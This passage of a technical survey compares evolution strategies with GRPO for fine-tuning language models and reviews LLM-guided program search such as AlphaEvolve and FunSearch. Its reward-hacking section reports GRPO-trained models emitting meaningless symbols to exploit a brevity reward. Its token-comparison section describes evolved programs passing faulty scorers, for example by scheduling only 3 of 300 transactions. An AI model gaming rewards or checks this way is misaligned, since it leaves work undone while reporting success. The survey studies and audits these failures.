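Qiu and colleagues claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. They base this on an experiment that trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward was the negative difference in length, in characters, between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. They trained the model on two questions, "Solve: 3+5=" and whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. They tested it on eight others, such as the capital of France. Each configuration had four runs of 1,000 iterations.

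The reward does not depend on whether an answer is correct. The answer "8" gets the highest reward for the first question, but so does any other single character. GRPO with no KL penalty, or with β = 0.01, sometimes exploited this by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this. ES did not produce such strings, even though it had no KL penalty.

ES also changed the model's answers less for the same reward. The better ES configuration averaged a reward of 0.919, where the maximum is 1, with a KL divergence of 0.81 from the original model, compared with 0.911 and 1.59 for the best GRPO configuration. Rewards also varied much less between ES runs. These averages exclude runs that hacked the reward, so they overstate GRPO's results with weak penalties.

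The paper offers two explanations. First, GRPO samples every token at random, so it has many chances to hit on a meaningless symbol that earns a high reward, and the update then makes that symbol more probable. ES perturbs the weights once and then uses the model's most probable token at every step. Second, if a model produces nonsense only with very precise weights, its perturbed copies will score badly, and ES will avoid it just as it avoids the narrow spike in the previous section.

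If the second explanation is right, ES is still vulnerable to hacks that survive perturbation. A model that replied "No" to everything would also get a high reward for brevity, and slightly perturbed copies of it would probably do the same. That hack would lie on a plateau of high reward, where ES tends to go. Whether ES resists reward hacking in general therefore depends on whether most hacks are fragile, and one experiment with one model and one scorer can't establish that.

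The two main ES configurations also had only eight runs in total. If ES hacked the reward in 30% of runs, all eight would still be clean about 6% of the time. The comparison also depends on the learning rate, since models trained with GRPO at the two lowest rates stayed close to the original and barely became more concise. A fairer test would apply equal optimization pressure with both methods on several scorers with known faults, including some that reward a robust kind of cheating.

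Hoy and colleagues' results support the narrower finding about KL divergence on the trained task. After training on Countdown, they measured an average divergence on Countdown problems of 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO. On tasks outside the training set, however, ES usually changed the model more.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the training task doesn't use. Abdi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. Under ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

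Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in succession. They used 100 ES iterations per task because 300 caused pronounced losses on the earlier tasks. After each task, they measured how far the weights had moved from the original model and tested the model on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The original model scored 77.5% on MMLU.

| After training on | Distance, ES | Distance, GRPO | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO |
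|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87.3 | 1.00 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 1.15 | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 1.65 | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 173.0 | 1.84 | 73.8% | 78.3% |

ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO. MMLU scores fell 3.7 points under ES and rose 0.8 under GRPO. But on IFEval, a test of following instructions, scores rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 under GRPO. The clearest loss was in a smaller Llama model, whose Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% while ES trained it on the other three tasks. Under GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. That comparison used only one run of each method.

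The KL penalty can't be the reason why GRPO moved the weights so little here, because these runs didn't use one. Hoy and colleagues explain the difference by the noise in the ES update. Most directions in a space of 4 billion weights have almost no effect on the task. In such a direction, the 30 z-scores have nothing to do with the perturbations, so the weighted average is pure noise. Its variance for each weight is α²/*N* per iteration, where α is the learning rate and *N* the number of copies. Nothing pulls the weight back, so it follows a random walk. After *T* iterations, the expected squared distance over *d* weights is

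α²*Td*/*N*.

With α = 0.00075, *T* = 100, *d* = 4 billion and *N* = 30, the formula gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of 86.6. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3. For 400 iterations, the formula gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.0. Nearly all of the movement under ES is therefore what a random walk would produce. A typical weight moves only about 0.0014 in the first 100 iterations, but the total distance is large because there are 4 billion weights.

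ES still learns the task because the noise in any one direction is small. Suppose the score rises steadily in one direction, and this slope accounts for a quarter of the variance in the copies' scores. The average step in that direction is then 0.5α, while the noise in it is about α/√30, or 0.18α. The useful steps add up because they all point the same way, while the noise partly cancels. Movement in the other 4 billion directions makes up most of the total distance but hardly affects the task score.

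The noise also keeps the weights drifting after the model has learned the task. In GRPO, when all of the model's answers to a question are correct, the advantages are zero and the reward no longer changes the weights. ES converts the copies' scores to z-scores, so even tiny differences between them produce an update of the usual length.

How far the weights move doesn't alone determine how much a model forgets. Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the final ES and GRPO models in different proportions and found no sharp drop in accuracy at any of the mixtures they tested. Over the same distance, moving in GRPO's direction harmed general abilities more than moving in the ES direction, which behaved much like a random one, but GRPO forgets less because it moves the weights much less. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* likewise found that large weight changes need not cause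 catastrophic forgetting, and traced the gains from ES to a sparse subset of the larger changes.

*LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), from the Cognizant group behind the original ES results, proposes a remedy called *anchored weight decay*, which pulls every weight a small fraction of the way back to its original value after each update. This stops a random walk from spreading indefinitely. With a pull of 1% per update, the variance of an otherwise free weight levels off at about the value it would reach after 50 updates without the pull. The original weights have to stay available, but streaming them from ordinary memory adds only 1–2% to the running time.

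In Cognizant's tests, ES with 30 copies reduced accuracy on earlier tasks by about 5 points on average, and anchored weight decay brought that drop close to zero without lowering accuracy on the new task. Using 256 copies also nearly eliminated the drop, as the formula suggests, but took more than eight times as much compute per iteration. Even with the decay, ES moved the weights considerably further than GRPO did, which is more evidence that the distance weights move is a poor measure of damage to earlier abilities.

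Cognizant also disputes that the damage is permanent. In one run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points in the first 300 iterations and then returned almost to its original level. This recovery is hard to explain by a random walk, which on average only moves the weights further from where they started. GRPO also caused forgetting in several settings, including a substantial loss in mathematics performance after training on logical reasoning. These results come from the method's developers and need independent replication.

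## Evolutionary search over programs written by language models

Evolution strategies and GRPO use scores to change a language model's weights. Program search leaves the weights unchanged and uses the model as a variation operator: the model reads programs that scored well and writes a new version. The scores determine only which programs appear in later prompts.

### One iteration of AlphaEvolve

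Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, in 2025. A user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program, which can be very poor, and an evaluator that scores programs. Suppose the problem is to place 26 circles of any size in a unit square, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The evaluator runs a program, checks that the circles fit and returns the sum of the radii. Going by the accounts of Georgiev and colleagues and of *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), one iteration has five steps:

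1. AlphaEvolve draws parent programs from an archive, favouring high scores but also variety.
2. It builds a prompt from the parents' code, the problem description and any advice from the user, such as a hint that larger circles probably belong near the middle.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code. A genetic algorithm would flip a random bit here, whereas the model might replace a random starting layout with a hexagonal one.
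4. The evaluator runs the new program within a time limit and scores it.
5. If the program is correct and ranks high enough, AlphaEvolve adds it to the archive, where it can become a parent.

The archive keeps variety in two ways. An island model splits the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and complexity, and keeps the best one in each cell. A short program then competes only with other short programs, so it can stay in the archive even if longer ones score higher. Using several language models may also help maintain variety. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheap one, perhaps because its weaker suggestions were more varied.

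Most of the human work goes into the problem description and the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours, on average, to set up a mathematical problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so other researchers have built open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems and beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 with equal budgets.

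### Programs that build and programs that search

Suppose the task is to connect 50 points with as many links as possible without creating triangles or loops of four links. An ordinary search changes the network by adding or removing one link at a time. Program search can instead change a program that builds the network. The best network, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 links, but it is so regular that a short program can generate it. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs favours simple, regular objects and avoids many of the irregular networks where a link-by-link search gets stuck.

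When scoring is fast, however, an ordinary search can try a huge number of networks in the time a language model takes to write one program. AlphaEvolve's *search mode* therefore evolves the timed search programs mentioned earlier, and a single call to the model can start a search through millions of objects.

In search mode, each new program starts from the best object found so far, and its score depends on how much it improves that object. Programs that explore widely tend to do well early, while programs that make fine adjustments do better later. Several programs in succession often produce the final object, and the last of them might not find it from a random start. It is also hard to assign credit, because much of the improvement may come from standard numerical optimisation inside the programs.

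In *generalizer mode*, a program has to build a solution for any problem size, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. This is harder, but it can produce a general construction that mathematicians can try to prove correct.

### FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, on the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For *n* = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set of the largest possible size. Mathematicians know the largest size only up to *n* = 6.

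FunSearch evolved one small function inside a fixed program. The function gave each list a priority, and the program went through the lists from highest to lowest, adding each one that didn't break the rule. To produce each new version of the function, FunSearch showed a language model two earlier versions in order of score, followed by the header of a new one for the model to complete. It divided the population into islands and, from time to time, emptied the worst half of them and restarted each with a copy of a top program from one of the remaining islands.

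After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch had found a cap set of 512 lists for *n* = 8, larger than any known before. A computer can verify it almost instantly by checking, for each of the 130,816 pairs of lists, that the set doesn't contain the one third list that would bring the total to zero. A related search raised a lower bound, from 2.2180 to 2.2184, on how fast cap sets grow with *n*. While reading the winning program, the researchers noticed a symmetry that helped them improve the bound further.

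FunSearch could evolve 10 to 20 lines of Python, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language. Thousands of samples are enough for it because it uses stronger models and gives them more information.

### What the searches have proved

The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix-multiplication code and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's practical uses. AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are easier for outsiders to check, because a construction proves that a result at least that good is possible, though not that it is the best possible.

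On most of their 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues rediscovered the best known solution, and on several they improved it. One improvement concerns the sets from the Lean example earlier, which contain a line in every direction. In a three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

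points. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The Lean proof establishes the formula for every such prime, whereas the search could test only some of them. The advance is small, however. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, and only the remainder is better.

Expert advice made a large difference on a related problem, finding small sets of another kind in a *q* by *q* grid. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of *q* log *q* points. When the researchers told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, without suggesting a method, it soon found sets that came close and eventually matched that figure.

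Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve to search for programs that fill a table with as many ones as possible so that no three rows and three columns meet in nine ones. Mathematicians had already proved that an 11 by 21 table can hold at most 116 ones. OpenEvolve found a table with 116, so that is the exact maximum. Bhan and colleagues settled three sizes in this way and gave lower bounds for 41 others, for $15 to $30 per size. They also tried seven sizes with known answers and matched four, so some of the 41 bounds can probably be improved. Of the seven programs that reached an exact value, two did little more than print a finished table, two used repeating patterns, and three repeatedly removed some ones and put others back.

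None of these results shows how much evolution contributed. The same language model might have found equally good programs without an archive.

### Simple baselines

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared purpose-built systems with two much simpler methods. The first samples programs independently from a single prompt. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without error, and asks for another batch, repeating this for a few generations. It ignores the programs' scores until the end, so it iterates without selection pressure.

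At least one of the two baselines matched or beat the purpose-built system in each of four settings. On nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows six of the nine problems, alongside AlphaEvolve's published results.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
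|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
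| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the small differences may be due to chance. The gap to AlphaEvolve is sometimes large. On the first autocorrelation inequality, none of the three $20 methods reached even 1.50992, which Georgiev and colleagues give as the record before AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve had an unknown and probably much larger budget, and more expert knowledge in its prompts. The comparison shows that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery adds little at $20, but not how much AlphaEvolve's machinery adds at its own budget. Gideoni and colleagues expect the pattern to hold at larger budgets, citing a later study that spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs.

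Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten competitions with a 24-hour limit. Independent sampling beat AIDE in only two, so seeing earlier programs evidently helped in these competitions. On ten hard optimisation problems, with 50 programs each, both sampling baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

In the remaining setting, the searches designed scripts that call a small language model several times to answer mathematics competition questions. Every search picked a script that scored well partly by luck, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions. All the chosen scripts did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. When Gideoni and colleagues retested each chosen script ten times, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. They then retested the most promising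 scripts from independent sampling before choosing one, and this script did about as well as taking the most common of ten answers.

The prompt and the formulation of the problem often mattered more than the search method. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with its standard prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. On another problem, an uncertainty inequality, every method improved the old bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the evaluator to allow a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

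### The same comparison in tokens

Comparisons of this kind usually give each method the same number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, point out that some programs take more tokens to produce than others. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run, whereas the prompt for an independent sample needs only the task description.

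The experiment tested three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, with GPT-5 mini writing the programs. Each method ran 40 times on each task, with 200 iterations per run, for a total of 600 runs. For comparison, the model also wrote 8,000 independent programs for each task. A proposal, meaning one new program from an evolutionary method, used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, and an independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000. One proposal used about as many tokens as six samples.

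To compare the methods at equal token use, Oved and colleagues divided a token budget among several evolutionary runs, choosing the number of runs that gave the best expected result. They compared this result with the expected best of all the independent samples that could be generated with the same budget. In the table, a ratio of 1.05 means evolution scored 5% higher. The ranges cover the three methods, and the last column repeats the equal-token comparison with a different language model.

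| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal tokens | Equal tokens, other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
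| PRISM (scheduling language-model requests) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini and an equal number of tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less on 12 of the 15 pairs. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the advantage was 23–28%.

These ratios were calculated after an audit of the winning programs. Before the audit, the largest advantage was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as much as independent sampling. That program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, but the scorer accepted the result. Oved and colleagues reran the leading programs from both sides and counted only those that scheduled all 300, which cut the ratio to 1.02. Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with a program that skipped transactions ranked first. But in the worst of those runs, the 69 top-ranked programs all used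 the same trick, because selection kept choosing programs that used it as parents.

Two other scorers had similar faults. Cloudcast's scorer calculated costs from prices supplied by the program being scored, and correcting this reduced one ratio from 1.08 to 1.05. PRISM's scorer accepted programs that served only 2% of requests, but its logs recorded the success rate, so the researchers could exclude those programs without rerunning anything. The evaluators for the two geometry tasks checked every output, and the audit found no exploits in them.

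The audit changed the results more than the switch to tokens did. With the exploits removed, 11 of the 15 pairs were within 5% at equal numbers of programs. Counting tokens raised that to 12 and lowered the average advantage only from 8.5% to 6.9%. The extra samples each used few tokens, but they improved scores little. Six times as many samples is about 2.6 doublings, and the last doubling of the sample pool had improved its best score by between 0% on circle packing and 3.6% on Cloudcast.

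Oved and colleagues add that their comparison window favours sampling. The 8,000 samples used 28 to 48 million tokens, depending on the task, and the comparison stops there, leaving out about four-fifths of the evolutionary data. By that point, sampling had almost stopped improving while evolution was still rising, so the margins are lower bounds on what longer runs would show. Some margins are also imprecise, with the 95% intervals for two of the Cloudcast pairs extending to 18% and 19%.

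The results with Gemini 2.5 Flash limit the main finding more seriously. Evolution was ahead by at least 6% on all nine pairs, and by 30% on average. On Cloudcast, where it had almost no advantage with GPT-5 mini, it was ahead by more than 50%. Oved and colleagues accept that the margin depends on the model as well as the task.

### A genetic algorithm in place of the model

Another way to test program search is to keep the evolution and replace the language model. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) did this for quantum error-correcting codes, which store *k* qubits of information in *n* physical qubits. A code's distance *d* is the smallest number of physical qubits on which errors can change the information undetected. A code with *d* = 2 can detect one error but can't correct it. The usual figure of merit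 is *kd*²/*n*, which is 12 for a well-known code with *n* = 144, *k* = 12 and *d* = 12.

The language models edited programs that generate codes of many sizes. A plain genetic algorithm mutated the same kind of program by changing numbers and by copying, deleting or reordering blocks of the program. The score was the sum of the highest *k* at each of eight grid sizes. The genetic algorithm averaged 1,037 over five runs, 47% more than the 704 from the language model's best program. It evaluated 14,000 codes, compared with 213,000 for the language model.

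However, all of the genetic algorithm's best codes had a distance of 2 or less, so they cannot correct errors. The model's programs produced codes with distances up to 12 and a figure of merit of 8, or 12 counting one that turned out to be two copies of the well-known code side by side. A second genetic algorithm, which changed the codes directly, found codes with distances of 4 to 6 at two grid sizes where the model's programs had failed, but their figure of merit was at most 4.

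The genetic algorithm maximised the only quantity in its score, which was not distance, so the comparison does not show that the language model understood distance better. The model's score did include a distance estimate, but the estimate was up to 12 times too high. One code with *n* = 360 and *k* = 40 had an estimated distance of 24 and a true distance of 2, which lowers its figure of merit from 64 to 0.44. A filter meant to catch implausible distances let this code through. Cruz-Benito and colleagues added exact distance calculations to the later searches and recalculated the distances of the earlier codes. The searches produced no code with a proven figure of merit above the best earlier one for its length.

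The comparison shows that a simple mutation operator can beat a language model at raising a simple score. It doesn't test whether the model needed evolution, because it has no arm in which the model wrote programs independently.

### Where repeated editing pays

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, reports ten new circle-packing records, for between 101 and 114 circles, at a cost of $27.72. The system is a single script that keeps one program at a time, asks a language model to rewrite it, and accepts the new version if the total score rises. Packomania, a public database of packing records, accepted the results. But the starting program had already beaten all ten records before the model edited it. The model's edits then raised the sum of the radii over twelve targets from 59.39 to 59.98, a 1% gain that came almost entirely from the first five iterations.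 The ten packings beat the old records by 2.59 in total, so at least 2.00 of this (77%) came from the starting program. The script did not beat the record for 26 circles, the size that other program-search systems use as a benchmark.

Circle packing is thus a task where a competent first program gets close to the best known result, and later edits can add little. In the eight-bit example, mutating good strings helped greatly because the alternative was a random string. A language model's first attempt is far from random because it already draws on the optimisation methods in the model's training data, so feedback helps only with the improvements that are left to make.

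The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues found that editing a good program kept improving the results with both models they tried, while independent samples levelled off well below what editing could reach. Similarly, Gideoni and colleagues found that sequential sampling scored 9% higher than independent sampling on their version of the problem. It also beat independent sampling on seven of the ten machine-learning competitions.

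Editing also needs a score that rewards partial progress. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve worked best when the score changes smoothly, and thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Beyond that, it is hard to predict which tasks will benefit. Oved and colleagues recommend checking whether search helps on a task before choosing a search method. The Cloudcast results are a reason to repeat that check with each new language model.

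## How fast a search converges

Researchers use *convergence* to mean three different things. A population converges when its candidates become nearly identical. A score converges when it stops improving. A search converges to the *optimum* when it finds the best possible candidate or, if the parameters are continuous, gets as close to it as we like. A search can stop changing without reaching the optimum.

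A population can become uniform, its score can level off, and the search can find the optimum, each without the others. Two-way tournaments fill a population of 100 with copies of its best candidate in about nine generations, even if that candidate is far from the optimum. A score can stay flat for millions of evaluations and then jump to its maximum. A genetic algorithm can find the optimum and then lose it.

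### Four scorers with the same best string

Exact running times are easiest to derive for the *(1+1) evolutionary algorithm*, which has one parent and one child. In each round it copies the parent, flips each of the *n* bits with probability 1/*n*, and keeps the child if it scores at least as well.

Suppose the scorer counts ones, and *i* bits are still wrong. The child improves if one wrong bit flips and nothing else does, which has probability

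*i* × (1/*n*) × (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1) ≥ *i*/(e*n*).

The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most e*n*/*i* evaluations. The score never falls, so the search waits at each value of *i* at most once. Adding up the waits gives at most

e*n*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*),

which is about e*n* ln *n* for large *n*, or 1,250 evaluations for 100 bits. Most of that time goes on the last few bits. With fifty wrong bits, an improvement takes about 5 evaluations, and with one wrong bit it takes about 270.

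A scorer called LeadingOnes counts only the ones before the first zero, so 11101111 scores 3. To improve the score, a mutation has to flip the first zero and leave the ones before it unchanged. Only one flip is therefore useful at any time, compared with up to *n* under the previous scorer. Each improvement takes about *n* evaluations near the start of the string and e*n* near the end, with an average of (e − 1)*n*. The bits after the first zero don't affect the score, so they stay random, and about half are already ones when the search reaches them. The search therefore needs about *n*/2 improvements, which take about (e − 1)*n*²/2, or 0.86*n*², evaluations in total.

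A Jump function counts ones but has a gap of low scores just below the optimum. With a gap of size 3, strings with one or two zeros score worse than strings with three. The search quickly gets down to three zeros and then has to flip all three at once, which takes about e*n*³ evaluations. A gap of size *k* takes on the order of *n*^*k* evaluations. For 100 bits and a gap of 3, even the best mutation rate, 3%, only reduces the number of evaluations from about 2.7 million to about 710,000.

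The last scorer, the needle in a haystack from the first section, gives 1 to the string of all ones and 0 to every other string. Since all the other strings score the same, the scores can't guide the search towards the string of all ones, and the time is of order 2^*n*.

| Scorer | Evaluations, roughly | *n* = 100 | *n* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of ones | e*n* ln *n* | 1,250 | 2,900 |
| LeadingOnes | 0.86*n*² | 8,600 | 34,000 |
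| Jump, gap of 3 | e*n*³ | 2.7 million | 22 million |
| Needle | 2^*n* | 10³⁰ | 10⁶⁰ |

All four scorers have the same best string. The difference in speed comes entirely from the scores they give to the other strings.

### Finding the optimum and keeping it

The (1+1) algorithm eventually reaches the optimum on every one of these scorers, because a single mutation can turn any string into any other. But the least likely mutation, which flips every bit, has probability *n*^−*n*, so on a sufficiently misleading scorer the average wait can approach 10²⁰⁰ evaluations for 100 bits.

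The canonical genetic algorithm, which uses proportionate selection, crossover and mutation but no elitism, lacks even this guarantee. Rudolph proved in 1994 that it does not converge to the optimum. His proof treats the whole population as the state of a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Mutation gives every population a positive probability of turning into any other in one generation. The chain therefore settles into a fixed long-run distribution in which every population has a positive probability, including those without the optimum. As a result, the chance that the current population contains the optimum approaches a limit below 1.

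Suppose all four strings in the eight-bit example were perfect. With a mutation rate of 1/8, a copy stays perfect about 34% of the time, so all four copies would be damaged about 19% of the time. The algorithm would later find the perfect string again, then lose it again. Elitism restores convergence, and so does recording the best string found so far. The theorem is a reason to save the best candidate, but it has little bearing on how quickly a genetic algorithm finds a good one.

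### The cost of dimension

With continuous parameters, a random mutation moves mostly sideways. Suppose the search is at distance *R* from a peak that falls off equally in all *d* directions. A mutation of size σ moves it towards the peak by σ*u*, where *u* is a standard normal number, and sideways by about σ√*d*. The new distance is approximately

*R* − σ*u* + σ²*d*/(2*R*).

The last term is the progress lost to sideways movement. It grows with *d*, while the useful movement σ*u* does not. To limit this loss, σ has to shrink to about *R*/*d*, and the progress shrinks with it. At the best σ, a search that keeps only improvements gains about 0.2*R*/*d* per evaluation on average. Halving the distance then takes about 3.4*d* evaluations, which is 340 for 100 parameters and 14 billion for a model with 4 billion weights.

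Averaging over a population reduces the sideways movement, and what remains is the random walk described in the comparison of ES with GRPO. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, compared one step of this walk with the progress it brings. If the reward is locally linear, an update from *N* copies moves the model along the gradient by α, the learning rate, on average, and sideways by about

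α√((*d* − 1)/*N*).

For 30 copies of a model with 4 billion weights, this is about 11,500α, so the update moves the model over ten thousand times as far sideways as forwards. This is why Hoy and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 10⁻⁴ between the total weight changes under ES and GRPO.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from this geometry that ordinary ES is ineffective and unstable for large language models, and proposes searching only a small space built from known descent directions. The geometry is right, but the conclusion doesn't fit the results in the earlier sections. ES with 30 perturbed copies per iteration raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Countdown from about 20% to 75% in 100 iterations. That run used 3,000 perturbed copies in total, while the formula above requires 14 billion evaluations just to halve the distance.

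### Few directions matter

The formula assumes that the reward falls off equally in every direction, so all sideways movement lowers it. If the reward depends strongly on only *r* directions, movement in the others barely changes it, and *r* replaces *d* in the calculation. If it depends on only one combination of weights, half of all small random perturbations improve it, however many weights the model has.

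Evidence for this predates the use of ES to fine-tune language models. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of parameters could be as effective as fine-tuning the full set. The 13-parameter experiment described earlier is a more extreme example. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea directly to ES. It argues that about 30 copies are enough because a small set of strongly curved directions accounts for most of the improvement. Cognizant's summary of that work, *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), adds that larger models are easier to optimise because they have a lower effective dimension.

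Many search directions can work even if only a few matter, because perturbations that differ in billions of irrelevant weights can have the same effect on the few combinations of weights that affect performance. *Neural Thickets* (2026) uses this idea to explain why models that are good at various tasks lie densely around the pre-trained weights. On this account, pre-training leaves the model in a broad region where most changes do little harm, and a few task-relevant directions run through that region.

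Low effective dimension probably explains most of why ES works at this scale, but the extra dimensions can still reduce the reward. Liang and colleagues observed that with fixed settings the reward often rises and then falls, under both ES and GRPO. They attribute the fall to the same uneven curvature. The steep directions reach good values early, while noise in the gently curved ones builds up slowly and eventually lowers the reward more than further training raises it. A run's last model may therefore be worse than an earlier one, even though the task and scorer stay the same.

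### Progress when every copy is worse

Dailey and colleagues, whose group also developed the original method, trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown for 500 iterations, with 30 perturbed copies, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. At the start, many of the copies scored better than the parent. Partway through, the fraction that did so fell to about zero, yet the parent kept improving. The same thing happened when they trained a small image classifier with 60,000 weights from scratch.

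A search that accepts only better candidates would have stopped there. ES continues because it uses the differences between the copies' scores. In a space of billions of dimensions, all random perturbations have almost exactly the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by a similar amount. Converting the scores to z-scores removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences show which directions lowered the score less than others. With these settings, the update moves the parent only about one eleventh of the length of a perturbation, so on a quadratic landscape the loss from curvature is about 1/120 as large.

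Two further tests support this account. The researchers evaluated the same 300 directions at several perturbation sizes. The scores were mostly positively correlated across sizes, so a direction that did relatively well at a large size also tended to do well at a small one. They also updated the model using only the best of the 30 directions, scaled down to the length of a normal update. This improved the model, but clearly less than the weighted average of all 30 did.

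Smaller perturbations (σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025) did produce copies that beat the parent, but training was much slower because the differences between the copies were too small to stand out from the noise. The fraction of improved candidates is therefore a poor sign of convergence for ES, although the one-fifth rule relies on it.

### When updates become linear

Sarkar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited copies, the average update points along the gradient in the limit of many parameters if σ shrinks faster than 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of parameters. A perturbation has length σ√*d*, so under this condition the copies get closer to the parent as *d* grows, and the score becomes nearly linear over the region they cover. The score must be smooth near the parent but may have jumps elsewhere.

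If σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d* as *d* grows, some effects of curvature can remain in the average update. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit. For example, the score *x*₁(*x*₂² + … + *x*_d²)/2 has zero slope at the origin in every direction. But random perturbations make each squared term average σ², so the average ES estimate of the slope in the first parameter is σ²(*d* − 1)/2. Each of the other parameters adds only σ²/2 to this error, but with enough of them the sum is large.

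Quadratic curvature causes no such error, because its effects on opposite perturbations cancel, as they did for −*x*² in the section on ES. All the copies in the Sudoku run could therefore score worse than the parent without pushing the average update in the wrong direction.

It's hard to say which case a particular language model falls into. For 7 billion weights, 1/√*d* is about 0.000012, and the σ of 0.001 in the Sudoku run is about 80 times larger. But the theorem gives no threshold for a single model. It describes what happens as models grow, assuming that the length of the weight vector does not grow with them. It also covers only the average update, not the sideways noise from using 30 copies.

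### Returns to reinforcement learning

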